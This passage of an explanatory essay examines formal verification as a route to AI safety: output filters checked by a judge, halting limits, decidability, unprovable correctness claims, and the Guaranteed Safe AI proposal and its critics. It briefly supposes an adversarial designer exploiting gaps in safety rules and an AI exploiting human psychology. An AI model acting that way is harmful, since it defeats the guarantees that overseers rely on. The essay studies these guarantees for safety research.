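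Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean, but the two versions differ. For example, to control one quantity, the paper uses bounds on four extra derivatives and the Lean version uses five. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that every argument in the paper is right. This kind of difference may not matter to a software customer, because any valid proof that the program meets its specification is enough if the specification is right.

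### Choosing a program with a proof

The impossibility theorems are about judging any program that someone might submit. The author of a new program has an easier task. A customer who needs a list sorted needs only one program that sorts and a proof that it does.

The author can write a program with the proof in mind, for example by adding a counter to a loop or a test before a memory access. Philipp's AI agents did this when they chose loops and data types that suited the verifier.

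Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from a few components that have the desired property, using operations that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems that we know have the property, and it doesn't require a method for judging systems built in other ways.

They also describe a filter that works for any AI model that always halts:

```
on input i:
    run the model on i and call its output o
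    if the judge approves o for input i, return o
    otherwise return a default output that the judge approves for i
```

The judge approves every output of this program. The proof has one case for each of the last two lines and doesn't depend on how the model works, so we can use a neural network that nobody understands and still prove that the whole system obeys the rule. But the proof needs a judge that always halts and, for each input, a default output that the judge approves. With a poor model, the system might also return the default so often that it is useless.

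The model must halt too, or the judge may never get an output to check. An ordinary neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs a limit on the loop as well. Melo and colleagues also suggest penalizing an AI system for running too long, but a penalty only makes long runs less likely, so a counter that stops the system is a much stronger guarantee.

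Melo and colleagues go further and say that once an AI system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, because we can in principle check every one.

With unlimited inputs, the claim is false. This program always halts:

```
on input n:
    run p on x for at most n steps
    if p has halted, return 1
    otherwise return 0
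```

For any program p and input x, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and returns 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always halts. It returns 0 on every input exactly when p runs forever on x, so a general method for deciding whether such programs always return 0 would solve the halting problem. A guarantee of halting lets us check each output as it appears, but we may still be unable to decide whether all outputs will be acceptable.

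### When the author cannot choose

A customer sometimes has to verify a program that already exists. If nobody is allowed to change the code to add counters or tests, there may be no proof that the program is correct, even if it is. Replacing the program doesn't always help, because the customer may want a proof that the new program behaves exactly like the old one. Case and Ralston's doubles show that two programs can behave identically even though a given theory cannot prove it.

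A trained neural network is also hard to rewrite to make it easier to verify. Its developers choose the overall design, but training sets the weights, so nobody picks each weight with a proof in mind. The filter described above avoids this difficulty only if someone can write a suitable judge.

For some tasks, no program has a suitable proof. If the customer accepts only PA proofs, for example, this is true of finding the lengths of all Goodstein sequences. Stronger theories have no suitable proofs for programs that compute certain other functions, but customers can usually do without functions that are so slow to compute.

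A harder case arises when a program's author, perhaps an AI system, says that the program is correct but that the customer's theory can't prove it. The consistency watcher shows that such a claim can be true. The customer should ask why the author believes the program is correct. In the watcher's case, the reason is that PA is consistent. The author can state this as an extra axiom and send a proof that uses it, and the customer can decide whether to accept the axiom.

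The author might instead prove that PA can neither prove nor refute the claim about the program. If the claim is that the program never breaks a safety rule, this result implies that the program is safe. An unsafe program would break the rule after some finite number of steps, and the record of those steps would let PA refute the claim. The customer still has to trust the theory in which the author proved that PA can't refute the claim.

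This doesn't work for halting. A program that searches for a contradiction in PA runs forever, but PA can't prove that it halts or that it doesn't. Its author could truthfully say that PA can't settle whether it halts, and a customer would be wrong to run it and expect an answer.

If the author offers no argument, the absence of a proof is no reason to trust the program, because programs with bugs have no valid proofs of correctness either.

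### The physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

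Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the world model and the specification are much greater obstacles than the proof. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for errors in the design of its landing computer, but this couldn't guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

We don't have good enough models of many of the dangers people worry about most. To prove a new virus is harmless, we might need to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, we would also need detailed measurements of a particular body and some way to confirm that the machine in front of us matches the one in the proof.

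None of these problems comes from incompleteness. Even if a theory could prove every true statement about a model, its proofs would not cover anything the model left out.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's authors, names Dickson's essay as one of the two most substantive critiques. Separately, Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but the calculated probability is only as reliable as the world model.

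Defenders also point out that useful specifications can be narrower than "causes no harm". For example, a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Comparing sequences with a list is an ordinary programming task, and verifying it doesn't require simulating a human body. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list, or a machine that someone had modified.

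Engineers build safe bridges without modelling every atom, by following design rules with generous safety margins. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI suggest that AI systems could prove that their own designs follow such rules. But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a weakness the rules don't cover, and the proof that the design follows the rules would still be valid.

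The world model can also allow for uncertainty by including every outcome that might happen, along with some that couldn't. A system that is safe in all of these cases is safe in reality. But if the model includes too many outcomes, we can't prove any useful system safe. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

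The two sides disagree less about software, which is easier to describe exactly than a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified tools and software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks most of the proposals are too immature to be useful soon, but that AI systems could already help make software more secure.
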